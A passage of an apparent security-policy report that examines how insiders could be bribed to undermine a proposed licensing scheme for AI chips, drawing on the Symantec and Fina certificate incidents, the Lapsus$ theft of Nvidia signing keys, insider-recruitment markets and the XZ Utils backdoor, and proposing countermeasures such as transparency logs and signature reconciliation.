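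If the office also required each chip to prove roughly where it was, servers that turned up in China would fail the check. Smugglers would then need someone who could override the check or sign without it, so bribery would shift towards the signers. That could still be an improvement, because a licensing office can watch a dozen signers more closely than it can watch every salesperson, broker and warehouse auditor in the trade.

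Each signer would also be a more valuable target. A smuggler who has not yet bought the servers can spend at most his expected profit on a bribe, $500,000 a server in the example. Once he has paid for them and has them in a Chinese warehouse, still locked, the hardware cost is sunk, and a lifetime of licences is worth up to the full $1 million a server. For 130 servers, the most he could offer rises from $65 million to $130 million. A corrupt signer could also serve several smugglers, while a corrupt freight agent can help only with the shipments he handles.

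### What renewal changes

The best reply is that a licence can expire long before the chip wears out. With Petrie's allowance of just under eight days per licence, a chip in constant use would need about 190 licences over an assumed working life of four years. If the smuggler's $65 million profit on all 130 servers is spread evenly over that time, one round of licences for them is worth about $340,000. A round is worth about $690,000 to an owner who has already paid for the hardware, but both sums are far below the insider's expected penalty of $5 million. One corrupt approval would therefore be worth much less than one diverted shipment, which today gives the buyer the chips for good.

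Renewal would also make late detection useful. Taiwanese investigators carried out their first searches in May 2026, after servers from the order had reached China, and nothing in the chips allowed anyone to stop the servers. A regulator that stopped renewing licences could have halted them within about eight days of use. At the example's prices, a smuggler needs about two years of use to recover the cost of the hardware, so discovery before then would leave him with a loss. AI chips probably earn more when they are new, which would shorten that period somewhat.

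Even a small risk of detection at each renewal would add up. If each round carried an independent 1% chance of detection, the chance of being caught at least once over 190 rounds would be about 85%. The risk accumulates this way only if someone reviews the customer afresh each time. If the first approval put the customer on a whitelist and a computer renewed the licences automatically, the later rounds would add almost no risk, and the first approval would be worth nearly as much as a diverted shipment.

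Another weakness of Petrie's design is that its licences carry numbers but no dates. A corrupt signer could sign 190 licences for each chip in one session and give them all to the smuggler, who would load them one after another for four years. For 1,040 chips that would take nearly 200,000 signatures, which a daily limit on the HSM should prevent. A more direct remedy would be for the chip to put a new random number in each request and accept only a licence that contains it, so that licences could not be signed in advance.

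Renewal offers no such protection against a corrupt firmware release that removes the licence check. A smuggler could also use the same release for many shipments and spread the cost of the bribe over all of them. At the example's premium of $62,500 a chip, the premium on 10,000 chips would cover a bribe of up to $625 million.

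## Symantec's unauthorized web certificates and the logs that exposed them

Certificate authorities are a closer model for an office that licenses chips than the phone and server cases, in which the employees never used a cryptographic key. These authorities vouch for websites by signing millions of messages with closely guarded private keys. In 2015, staff at Symantec, a security company that was then one of the largest authorities, signed certificates for google.com without Google's permission. The staff apparently meant no harm, and Google found out from a public log.

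### What a certificate authority does

When someone visits google.com, the browser must confirm that the server belongs to Google. The server presents a certificate, a short file that ties a domain name to a public key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The browser accepts the certificate if the signature traces back to a CA in its root store, a built-in list of the CAs it trusts.

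Any CA in the root store can generally sign for any domain. Google may buy its certificates from one company, but a browser would accept a google.com certificate from another company on the list. Someone who holds such a certificate and its private key can pose as Google to anyone whose internet traffic they can intercept, such as the users of a Wi-Fi network they control. The victims see no warning when they type their passwords.

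In 2011 attackers did this kind of damage from outside, by breaking into the Dutch CA DigiNotar and using its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the attack prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs run by several independent organisations. A domain's owner can search the logs for certificates it did not order, but the system does not stop a CA from signing them.

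### Test certificates for google.com

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a Symantec brand, signed a pre-certificate for google.com and www.google.com. A pre-certificate is a signed draft that a CA sends to the logs before it issues the final certificate, and browser makers treat signing one as equivalent to issuing the certificate. This one was for an extended validation (EV) certificate, which requires stricter checks on the applicant. Chrome had required CAs to log EV certificates since January. Google found the entry in the logs and announced it four days later (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*).

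The pre-certificate was valid for only one day, and Google had no reason to think its users were at risk. Symantec's quality assurance staff had been testing a product with a tool that ordered certificates automatically. Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015) says that the tool created each private key in memory and then destroyed it, so nobody could have used the certificates. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did not fully accept this. Its *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of Symantec's failures, says that Symantec personnel would have had access to the private keys.

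Symantec could have run its tests with a separate CA that no browser trusted. In the forum discussion *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident* (Wilson, 2015), Gervase Markham of Mozilla guessed that the testers wanted realistic conditions. Engineers who test a chip licensing system would be similarly tempted to use the real key, because chips in customers' data centres would reject a licence signed with a test key. It would be safer to give the engineers their own chips that trust only the test key.

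Symantec dismissed three employees. They had passed its induction and security training, according to ITPro's *Symantec employees fired over fake security certificates*.

The company then audited more than 100,000 test certificates, going back to 1995, and reported that it had wrongly issued 23 for domains owned by five organisations. Six were for Google and seven for Opera, another browser maker. Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google found several more using only the public logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec reopened its investigation and found another 164, for domains with 76 different owners. Rob Stradling, who worked for the rival CA Comodo, counted 184 on the list that Symantec published.

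Symantec also found 2,548 test certificates for domains that nobody had registered, after first counting 3,073. (Google's post gives 2,458, perhaps by mistake.) These certificates carried less risk, since the domains had no websites to impersonate. The industry's rules had allowed most such certificates until April 2014, and Symantec had not updated its own policy when the rules changed.

Symantec had far better records than Google and a strong reason to search them, yet it missed certificates that Google quickly found in public data. A licensing office that investigated itself might do no better, even if its investigators were honest.

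### Why the two-person rules did not prevent it

CAs and browser makers set common standards through an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum. Its rules already required dual control whenever staff backed up, stored or recovered a CA's private key. For EV certificates, the rules also forbade the same person from both validating an application and authorizing the certificate.

The first rule did not help because nobody stole or copied Symantec's key. The testers sent requests to a system that was authorized to use the key, and it signed them as designed.

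The second rule should have helped, but employees could get around it. Symantec's authentication staff, who normally checked applicants, had a special review process for internal test certificates, and company policy limited this process to domains that Symantec owned. In a later report, which Mozilla quotes, Symantec admitted that some testers could use old tools to obtain certificates without any review. The authentication staff also sometimes skipped checks for colleagues, and some of them requested test certificates themselves.

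Recognizing this error took no special skill, unlike spotting a backdoor in firmware, because everyone at Symantec knew that the company did not own google.com. The reviewers probably suspected nothing because they saw a familiar colleague doing a routine test. A bribed employee could exploit that trust by describing a corrupt request as a test.

A computer could have compared each requested domain with a list of those Symantec owned, regardless of who had asked. (Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, has since automated the checks on applicants.) Symantec did add such a check, but Wilson's *Symantec Action Items regarding misissued test certs* relays the company's explanation that its software initially checked the domain only after signing the certificate, which allowed a few more bad certificates through. The order would matter even more for Petrie's chip licences, because a regulator could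 not recall them once issued.

The rules also required CAs to review a random 3% of their certificates every quarter. If Symantec's samples had included test certificates, they should have contained about 76 of the 2,548 issued for unregistered domains. Either the samples left out test certificates, or the reviewers used the same outdated policy and saw nothing wrong.

Symantec's audits for the year to November 2015 also found that unauthorized employees had access to certificate issuance, and that the company had failed to renew background checks on trusted staff or review its application and system logs. Symantec did not fix the last of the access problems until June 2016.

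### From dismissals to distrust

Google required Symantec to log all certificates issued from June 2016 on, not just the EV ones. It also demanded an outside audit of whether employees could have used the test tool to get certificates whose private keys they controlled, and whether anyone could tamper with Symantec's internal logs. Symantec hired Deloitte to look for other bad certificates among about 2.18 million active ones. It also tightened access to its test tools by requiring a justification from senior leaders of two teams and approval from the heads of engineering and policy compliance.

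These approvals did not cover four partner companies, which had no access to the test tools but could approve certificates under Symantec's keys. In January 2017 an outsider reported bad certificates from one of them, CrossCert in South Korea, and the number eventually reached 127. Symantec's software screened every request and blocked those that broke the rules or contained risky words, including "test", until someone cleared the warning, which CrossCert's staff could do. When Mozilla's community asked whether anyone reviewed the records of cleared warnings, Symantec replied "No". Symantec checked the partners mainly by reading their outside audits, and CrossCert had narrowed its audit to save money.

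Richard Sherman's employer had made a similar mistake with the customers it exempted from its unlocking conditions. A licensing office would need to examine every override, because a corrupt employee would use overrides if the ordinary checks worked.

Markham (2017), in *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps*, ranked the test certificates among Symantec's major failures. The browser makers agreed to gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Under Mozilla's timetable, Firefox would reject the older certificates from May 2018 and the rest, with some exceptions, from that October. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, another CA, in 2017.

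About three years passed between the google.com pre-certificate and the last planned stage, even though website owners could switch to another CA. Chip owners couldn't switch under Petrie's scheme, because nobody else could sign for their chips. Withdrawing trust from a careless signer would stop honest owners' chips as well, so outsiders could expose the signer but would have much less power to punish it.

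### How a tamper-evident log works

The public logs would have been of little use if an operator could have quietly deleted the google.com entry. A hash chain is the simplest way to make such a deletion detectable. The first entry, e₁, has the hash h₁ = H(e₁). Each later hash covers the new entry and the previous hash, so hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. If someone alters entry 500, its hash and every later hash change.

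A dishonest operator could alter an entry and then recalculate the rest of the chain. To detect this, someone outside the operator's control has to keep a copy of a recent hash, which will not match the recalculated one. A hash chain is also slow to check, because a reader may have to recalculate nearly a million hashes to confirm that an early entry is in a chain of a million.

Certificate Transparency logs use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. In a log of eight entries, the operator hashes each entry to get h₁ to h₈, then joins and hashes neighbouring pairs to get h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The next round produces h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, and the last produces a single hash called the root. The operator signs and publishes the root, which depends on every entry in the log.

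An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For entry 3, the operator supplies h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈, and the reader does the rest:

1. Hash entry 3 to get h₃.
2. Combine h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄.
3. Combine h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get h₁₂₃₄.
4. Combine h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈ and compare the result with the published root.

If they match, the entry is in the log, because nobody has a practical way to find different data that would produce the same root. Proving this for a log of eight entries takes three supplied hashes, and each doubling adds one more. A log of a million entries needs about 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and these take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

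A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier version. Suppose an auditor saved the root, h₁₂₃₄, when the log had four entries. Once the log has eight entries, the operator supplies h₅₆₇₈, and the auditor combines it with the saved root. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Logs whose sizes are not powers of two need slightly longer proofs, but 21 hashes are enough for a million entries.

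An operator could still show one version of the log to the public and another to a chosen victim. Readers of the log can catch this by comparing the roots they have received. Neither proof can reveal a certificate that nobody submitted to the log. Many browsers therefore reject any certificate that lacks signed timestamps from at least two logs. Each timestamp is a log operator's promise to include the certificate.

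AI chips could apply the same rule to licences. Each chip would store a log operator's public key and refuse any licence without that operator's signed receipt. An insider who used the signing key to forge a licence would then have to record it in the log, leaving evidence of the forgery, or corrupt the log operator as well.

### Fina and the log that nobody read

Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve unauthorized certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses this address for a free service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Someone who impersonated the service and intercepted its traffic could send users to false sites. All twelve certificates were in public logs, but no one raised the alarm until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

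Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it runs its own logs and a service that warns customers about unauthorized certificates. It admitted that this service ignored certificates for numerical addresses, that its staff received too many alerts to review by hand, and that it had not turned on alerts for all its own domains. When outsiders reported the problem, Cloudflare's staff misjudged two warnings before a message on a public mailing list reached the right team on 3 September. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) lists three certificates that were still valid that day.

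Fina had already revoked the other nine, some within minutes of issuing them, so its staff had dealt with these certificates repeatedly without recognizing the problem. Fina said they were internal tests in which someone had entered the wrong address. Perincic, in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, explains that Fina's published procedures had allowed such tests on the live system since 2019. Fina's periodic audits concentrated on certificates that customers had requested. A reader pointed out that Fina's first public report had omitted a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address that belongs to Oracle.

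Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not trust Fina by default, although Microsoft did. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. The discovery depended on luck, because most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 does not require certificates to be in a log, so a malicious employee could have kept these certificates out of the logs.

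Even fewer people would have a reason to check a log of AI chip licences. Google knew which certificates it had ordered and had a reason to look for others. A smuggler who receives an improperly issued licence will not report it, and the licence may not name an innocent company that would. An honest owner might discover a theft by searching for licences issued for its own chips, but would learn nothing about chips registered to a front company.

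A public log could also reveal who owns how many chips. One participant in Wilson's forum discussion, writing as "the perennial bad guy", said he would use the logs to find Symantec's customers and send them fake security warnings. Publishing only a hash of each licence, mixed with a secret random number, would protect customers. But outsiders could not then tell a good entry from a bad one, so people with access to the approved requests would have to do most of the checking.

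### Counting signatures inside a signing service

The office that signs licences can run its own check by comparing what the HSM has signed with what the office approved. Some HSMs can count how many times they use a key. Suppose the counter only goes up, no operator can reset it, and the HSM sends a signed reading to a reconciliation team each evening. The approvals department separately sends the team every request it approved that day. No one on the team can sign licences or approve requests.

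The team first subtracts the previous evening's reading from the new one and compares the result with the number of requests. It then matches individual items by hashing each approved licence and looking for the same value among the hashes recorded by the HSM, which has to record the hash of everything it signs. The figures below are invented.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
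| Counter at start of day | 48,210 | 48,250 | 48,292 |
| Counter at end of day | 48,250 | 48,292 | 48,330 |
| Signatures made | 40 | 42 | 38 |
| Requests approved | 40 | 41 | 38 |
| Signatures matching a request | 40 | 41 | 37 |
| Signatures without a request | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On Tuesday the HSM made 42 signatures for 41 requests. The team matches 41 signatures to requests, leaving number 48,271, made at 18:42 with a particular operator's smart card. The operator may have an innocent explanation, such as a test or a licence signed twice after a computer crashed. The team should still treat the extra signature as an incident until someone other than the operator confirms the explanation.

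On Wednesday, an operator signed a false licence in place of one approved request. The totals still agree, so a team that only counted would have missed the swap. Matching the hashes exposes both the false licence and the unsigned request, and the customer who never received a licence would probably complain too.

A hash alone does not show which chip the false licence was for, so the signing service should keep a copy of every licence where operators cannot edit it. Under Petrie's design, a daily check would still leave the smuggler with most of one allowance, but a regulator that knew which chip had received the false licence could refuse the next one. A false firmware release would not run out, so the chipmaker would do better to reconcile before sending any release to customers.

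The team needs to start from the signatures and look for a request behind each one. Fina's auditors concentrated on customers' certificates, so they paid too little attention to those that no customer had ordered. Test signatures would also need approved requests, since otherwise anyone could explain away a discrepancy by calling it a test. To check whether the team is still paying attention, a manager could occasionally arrange an unrequested signature for a nonexistent chip and see whether anyone reports it by the next day.

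Like a log, reconciliation does not catch a front company whose application an officer has approved. It also covers only the HSMs that the team knows about. If the office keeps copies of the key in several devices, each device needs its own counter. A reading lower than the previous day's should raise an alarm, because someone may have restored an old backup.

An insider who had copied the key could sign licences on another computer without changing any of these counters. But if chips accepted only licences with a receipt from an independent log, the insider would have to submit each forgery to that log. The reconciliation team could then detect the forgery because its log entry would match no approved request and no signature made by the office's HSMs.

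## Extortion groups that recruit insiders, and the leaked Nvidia certificates

In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates and the private keys needed to use them, and published them. The keys signed Windows software rather than chip firmware, so they gave nobody control of an AI chip. Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members, some of them teenagers, based mainly in Britain and Brazil. The group also offered to pay employees for access to their companies' systems, but there is no public evidence that anyone at Nvidia accepted.

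### What Lapsus$ took and what it demanded

Nvidia became aware of the intrusion on 23 February and later confirmed that Lapsus$ had stolen company data, according to ITPro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*. The group claimed to have a terabyte of data and released about 150 gigabytes, according to the *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that studied major cyberattacks. The review describes the attack without naming Nvidia in its main text.

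Tom's Hardware reported that the leak included more than 70,000 employee email addresses and scrambled passwords, and that hackers then cracked many of the passwords. Nvidia had just over 20,000 employees, so the list probably covered former staff and people with several accounts. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia hackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm, DLSS source code, more*, the group also claimed to have information about unreleased chips, including Hopper, the design behind the H100.

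Lapsus$ first demanded that Nvidia issue an update removing Lite Hash Rate (LHR), a limit enforced in firmware that slowed cryptocurrency mining on some gaming cards sold since February 2021. The group threatened to leak more files if Nvidia refused. When the threat failed, it offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million and a share of the buyer's proceeds. The board could not establish whether anyone paid.

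The group next demanded that Nvidia permanently make its graphics drivers open source. Computing's *Hackers warn Nvidia to open-source their GPU drivers or face data leak* reports that the group set a Friday deadline. According to PortSwigger's *Unusual demand follows request that hardware firm removes mining hashrate limiters*, the group threatened to otherwise release the complete design files for all recent Nvidia GPUs, including some not yet on sale.

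The LHR demand was an attempt to coerce a whole company into signing an update. If Nvidia's managers had given in, their staff could have reviewed, approved and signed it by the usual procedure, without breaking any two-person rule. An extortionist could make the same demand about a licence check. If a regulator had to co-sign any firmware that changes the check, the extortionist would have to coerce two organisations, but Petrie's design doesn't require this.

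Nvidia had already removed the limit from one model of card by accident. In March 2021 it published a test driver containing code meant for internal development, which disabled the limiter. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people who had downloaded it could keep using it.

### Why Windows accepted expired certificates

A code-signing certificate links a company's name to a public key, so a computer can check who signed a program. VeriSign, a certificate authority, issued both of the leaked Nvidia certificates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* explains that one was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018, so both had expired years before the theft.

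People want old Windows software to keep working after the certificate used to sign it expires. The usual solution is a timestamp, a signed statement from a trusted outside service that records when the developer signed the program. Windows can then accept a program signed in 2017 with a certificate that expired in 2018. A thief who steals that certificate's key in 2022 can sign new programs, but can't get an honest service to date the signatures 2017.

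Windows did not apply this rule to every driver, a program that lets the operating system control a piece of hardware. It required a timestamp for certificates issued after 29 July 2015 but treated older ones more leniently, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. A thief could therefore sign a driver in 2022 with a key from 2011, and Windows could not tell it from an old Nvidia driver.

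Revoking the certificates would not have solved the problem, because the Windows check on drivers enforces neither expiry nor revocation, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse*. The article also says that Windows 10, from build 1607, required extended validation certificates on computers with Secure Boot turned on. Nvidia's leaked certificates were not of this type, but the rule exempted drivers whose certificates predated a July 2015 cut-off.

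Criminals began using the keys within days. On 5 March Florian Roth, a security researcher, shared searches for malicious files that carried Nvidia's signature. Threatpost reported that the files included Mimikatz, a tool for extracting passwords from Windows, and programs for remotely controlling a victim's computer, such as Cobalt Strike beacons and Quasar RAT. Someone had also signed a Windows driver. Drivers are especially useful to attackers because they run with enough privilege to switch off security software. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes attackers doing this with drivers signed using certificates stolen from another victim.

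An expiry date on a chip's signing key would have the same weakness unless the chip could tell when someone made the signature. A chip can't safely rely on a clock that its owner controls. A version counter wouldn't stop a thief who had the firmware key either, because the thief could sign malicious firmware with any version number. The chip would have to stop trusting the stolen key, which is the purpose of the key revocation feature described in the H100's product brief.

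### Keys leaked from other manufacturers

Replacing a key is easiest when the device stores the corresponding public key in software. In late 2022 Google's Android security team disclosed that criminals had signed malware with platform keys belonging to several manufacturers, including Samsung, LG and MediaTek. A manufacturer uses its platform key to sign the core of the Android system on its phones. An app signed with the same key can run with the same privileges as that core, which gives it almost complete access to the phone.

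Google advised the manufacturers to replace the keys. A manufacturer could do this with a system update that trusted a new key, but a phone that no longer received updates would continue to trust the old one. Google did not explain how the keys had leaked, so the case is not evidence of either hacking or insider theft.

Keys fixed in hardware are much harder to replace. In October 2022 someone published firmware source code for computers with Intel's Alder Lake processors. Intel confirmed the code was genuine and said a third party appeared to have leaked it. Mark Ermolov, who researches Intel hardware, found that the files included a private key for Boot Guard, Intel's version of secure boot.

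In Boot Guard, as in other forms of secure boot, the manufacturer burns a hash of its public key into the machine. The machine uses that key to check a signed list naming a second key, then uses the second key to check the first part of the firmware. Someone with the private keys could sign malicious firmware that passed both checks. It was unclear whether any computer on sale accepted the key that Ermolov found. If one did, its manufacturer could not revoke the key, because nobody can rewrite the burned-in hash.

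The theft from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, was more serious because the keys belonged to products that customers were using. An extortion group called Money Message attacked MSI in the spring of 2023, demanded $4 million and published stolen files when it did not get the money. The security company Binarly found two kinds of key among them:

- Keys for signing firmware updates affected 57 MSI products. MSI could replace these through a new update, provided that customers installed it.
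- Boot Guard keys affected 116 products. MSI could not revoke those whose hashes it had burned into the hardware.

To exploit MSI's leaked keys, an attacker still had to get malicious firmware onto someone else's computer, either through physical access or by first gaining control of its software. This protected many customers, who did not want to install such firmware. A smuggler with AI chips, by contrast, would own the hardware, have all the time he needed and want the firmware that removed the licence check. The same kind of leak would therefore do much more damage to a licensing system.

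An HSM could have prevented these thefts if the manufacturer had created the key inside it and never let a usable copy out. Since June 2023 the CA/Browser Forum's rules have required companies to keep the private keys for new publicly trusted code-signing certificates in secure hardware. The rules do not cover the keys that chipmakers use to sign their own firmware, because no public certificate authority issues certificates for those keys.

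### How Lapsus$ got into Nvidia

The best public evidence about the route into Nvidia comes from a London trial in 2023. Prosecutors showed the jury Telegram messages in which Lapsus$ instructed a hired outsider to call Nvidia's help desk, pose as an employee and try to get login details. WBU's *The 17-year-old Albanian wants 4 million USD after the hacking he did* describes the messages but does not say whether the call worked.

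Lapsus$ also partly described how it got in when it complained that Nvidia had broken into one of its machines and encrypted the stolen data. It said Nvidia did this through the device-management connection that the group had used to reach an employee network. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nvidia Admits Hackers Stole Employee and Internal Data* notes that Nvidia had not commented on the claim. If the claim is true, the group used an employee's access, but it could have stolen that access or obtained it by deception.

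The jury convicted a 17-year-old of taking part in attempts to blackmail Nvidia and the telecoms company BT, according to The Record's *British court convicts two teen Lapsus$ members of hacking tech firms*. His co-defendant, Arion Kurtaj, was unfit to stand trial, so jurors decided only whether he had committed the acts. LBC's *Jury finds teenager responsible for computer hacking spree* reports that the charges against the pair included threatening to publish Nvidia's intellectual property. Police had arrested both in January 2022, a month before the attack on Nvidia, and released them under investigation.

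### What Lapsus$ offered employees

On 10 March 2022, after the Nvidia attack, Lapsus$ publicly advertised for insiders at telecoms, software, gaming, call-centre and server-hosting companies. Rapid7's *Cybercriminals recruiting effort highlights need for proper user access controls* (2022) says the group wanted people who could provide remote access to a corporate network. *Lapsus recent techniques tactics and procedures*, by the security company NCC Group, suggests that working from home helped recruiters because many more employees had remote access they could sell.

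Some of the group's largest offers were for SIM swaps, in which a phone company's employee moves a customer's number to a SIM card that the attacker controls. The attacker then receives the login codes that banks and employers send to that number. Lapsus$ offered as much as $20,000 a week for access to carriers' systems, or about $1 million a year. By comparison, AT&T's best-paid corrupt employee averaged $86,000 a year. But Lapsus$ could advertise such sums without paying them, and the board does not report that anyone received this much. It heard of shop employees doing SIM swaps for as little as $500 to $1,000.

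Bribing insiders was only one of the ways Lapsus$ got into companies, and perhaps not the main one. Private chats leaked to KrebsOnSecurity (2022) show that the group often bought its first access from online markets that sold entry to hacked computers, along with any passwords stored on them. Its members had no trouble "buying, stealing or sweet-talking their way into employee accounts". A chipmaker that watched only for disloyal staff would miss an attacker who had bought a loyal employee's password.

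The Cyber Safety Review Board also found weaknesses at outsourcing companies that ran help desks and customer support. Some clients had left these companies out of their security planning, even though the contractors' staff could reach sensitive systems. Contracts often did not specify who was responsible for preventing an attack or responding to one. Symantec's four partners had posed a similar problem, since their staff could approve certificates under Symantec's keys. A licensing office should treat contractors as signing insiders if they can reset a signer's password or register a new device in a signer's name.

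The board based its findings on public reports and on evidence from nearly 40 organisations and people, including targeted companies. Some of the companies that Lapsus$ attacked declined to take part, so the board may have missed cases of bribery that those companies preferred not to discuss.

### Recruitment and prices since 2025

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' personal data. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet, but Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. The attack may have cost Coinbase up to $400 million, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals recruiting insiders at specific organizations*. Customers allege in a lawsuit that one agent, who worked for an outsourcing company, sold photographs of account data for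 $200 each.

The security company CrowdStrike dismissed an employee in late 2025 for sharing pictures of his screen with outsiders. A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters had published screenshots of CrowdStrike's internal systems. The group said it had agreed to pay him $25,000 for access and had received login cookies, which keep a user signed in, but that CrowdStrike had already shut him out. CrowdStrike said nobody had breached its systems.

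The attempt to recruit Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, is unusually well documented because he wrote about it in September 2025. A man who claimed to represent the Medusa extortion group offered him 15% of any ransom for access to his work laptop. The recruiter then raised the offer to 25%, predicted a ransom in the tens of millions and offered a deposit of half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000. Tidy had told a senior editor and was stalling for time. The criminals then bombarded his phone with login approval requests, and the BBC cut off his access as a precaution.

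An organised market now connects recruiters with employees. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, found brokers, referral bonuses and escrow services in this market, according to ITPro's *The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore* (2026). An escrow service holds the money until both sides have done what they promised. This removes one of an insider's reasons to refuse, the fear of not being paid. But it also adds another person who could be arrested and identify the insider.

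*Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, October 2026) describes employee access as a market that enables fraud, account takeovers and the manipulation of shipments. In January 2026, the Japanese technology site @IT reported that the security company Check Point had found advertisements for insiders at Apple, Samsung and Xiaomi. All three make devices that depend on signed software, although the article does not mention any request for signing keys.

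| What the recruiter wanted | Sum offered or paid | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A SIM swap by a shop employee | $500–1,000 | Cyber Safety Review Board |
| SIM swaps by a carrier's employee | up to $20,000 a week | Cyber Safety Review Board |
| Help with SIM swaps in the United States, 2025 | $10,000–15,000 | @IT |
| Help with customs checks or cargo | $500–5,000 | @IT |
| An insider at a cloud provider | up to $10,000 | @IT |
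| Removal of a ban on a social media account | $1,000–7,000 | ITPro |
| False tracking data from a FedEx employee | $1,000 a day | ITPro |
| Access to CrowdStrike's network | $25,000 | The hackers' own claim |
| Access to a BBC laptop | $55,000 deposit and 25% of the ransom | Joe Tidy |

Most of these sums are much smaller than the $65 million a smuggler could have gained from the Taiwanese server order, so a licensing office should not assume they are the largest offers its staff might receive.

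The offer to Tidy is a better guide because it rose with the criminals' expected income. AT&T's bribed employees received about a sixth of Fahd's known takings, close to the 15% Tidy was first offered. At 25%, the insider's share of $65 million would be about $16 million. An insider promised a percentage would still have to trust the criminals to report the ransom honestly, which may be why the recruiter also offered a deposit.

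### Using a key without copying it

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that recruited employees handed over their login details, approved login requests or carried out the attacker's instructions themselves. None of this requires copying a key, so an HSM would not stop a signing operator who did the same. Criminals have also submitted malicious drivers to Microsoft's signing service and received genuine signatures for them.

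Handing over a password is the easiest of these to prevent. The board found that physical security keys, which prove the user's identity cryptographically to the real website, were the most resistant to the attacks it studied. A signing office could also put the HSM in a locked room with no outside network connection, so that an operator could not sell remote access to it. A bribed operator would then have to carry the bad request into the room, where colleagues might notice it in person or on camera.

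Approvals by phone need a different remedy, because even an honest approver can approve a bad request. Attackers sometimes sent employees repeated requests, often late at night, until one of them pressed yes. Some companies made this harder by requiring the employee to type in a number from the login screen. For a chip licence, the approver's own device should display the chip's identity, the customer and the allowance, and require the approver to enter a code calculated from those details. A tired approver then could not approve by pressing one button, and malware on the requester's computer could not swap in another licence unnoticed.

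An operator who deliberately signs a bad licence would pass all these checks, so the office would still need independent review, signing limits and daily reconciliation. It could also copy Coinbase's idea and reward employees who report a recruiter before anything happens. The reward would not have to match a bribe of several million dollars, because an honest report carries no risk of prison. Offering it could also make recruiters wary of asking employees to approach their colleagues, as Fahd did at AT&T.

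## The XZ Utils backdoor and tampering before code is signed

A signing office with honest staff and a well-guarded key can still sign malicious firmware if someone has altered the code beforehand. In early 2024 a maintainer of XZ Utils, a free compression program used in most versions of Linux, published two releases that carried genuine signatures but contained a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about a month later while investigating why logins to a test machine had slowed by half a second.

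### What the signers see

When two operators sign a firmware release, they typically give the HSM a hash of the file. They can compare this hash, usually written as 64 characters if made with the common SHA-256 method, with the one on the release form. If the two match, the operators know they are signing the file that the build team sent. But they learn nothing from the hash about what the firmware does, because the hash of a file with a backdoor looks as random as any other.

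Giving the operators the whole file would not help much. Developers write firmware as source code, which programmers can read. A build system then turns it into binary code, which a chip can run but people can analyse only slowly and with special tools. The operators would still be approving something they could not read, as signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit did in 2025.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

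For years XZ Utils had one maintainer, Lasse Collin, who ran it as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him a harmless change, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Jia Tan went on to contribute useful work. From April 2022 other people complained by email that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand over the project. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. Many of the complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to pressure Collin.

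By the end of December 2022, 14 months after that first message, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly. They waited almost another 14 months before planting the backdoor. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, found that Jia Tan's largest contributions were to documentation and translations, which attract less scrutiny than code. Jia Tan also set up the project's new home on GitHub, a site for sharing code, which gave them control of it. Only eight of Jia Tan's changes turned out to be malicious.

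In March 2023, Jia Tan also arranged to receive the bug reports from a Google service that tests open-source software. A year later, after the first backdoored release, a testing tool began to report errors in XZ Utils. Jia Tan published a change that supposedly fixed the errors, then quietly altered the backdoor to stop them. Richard Sherman's fraud continued for a similar reason, because an employee's warning went to a man who also worked for one of Sherman's companies. A chipmaker could avoid this by sending each report about its firmware to someone besides the developer responsible for the code.

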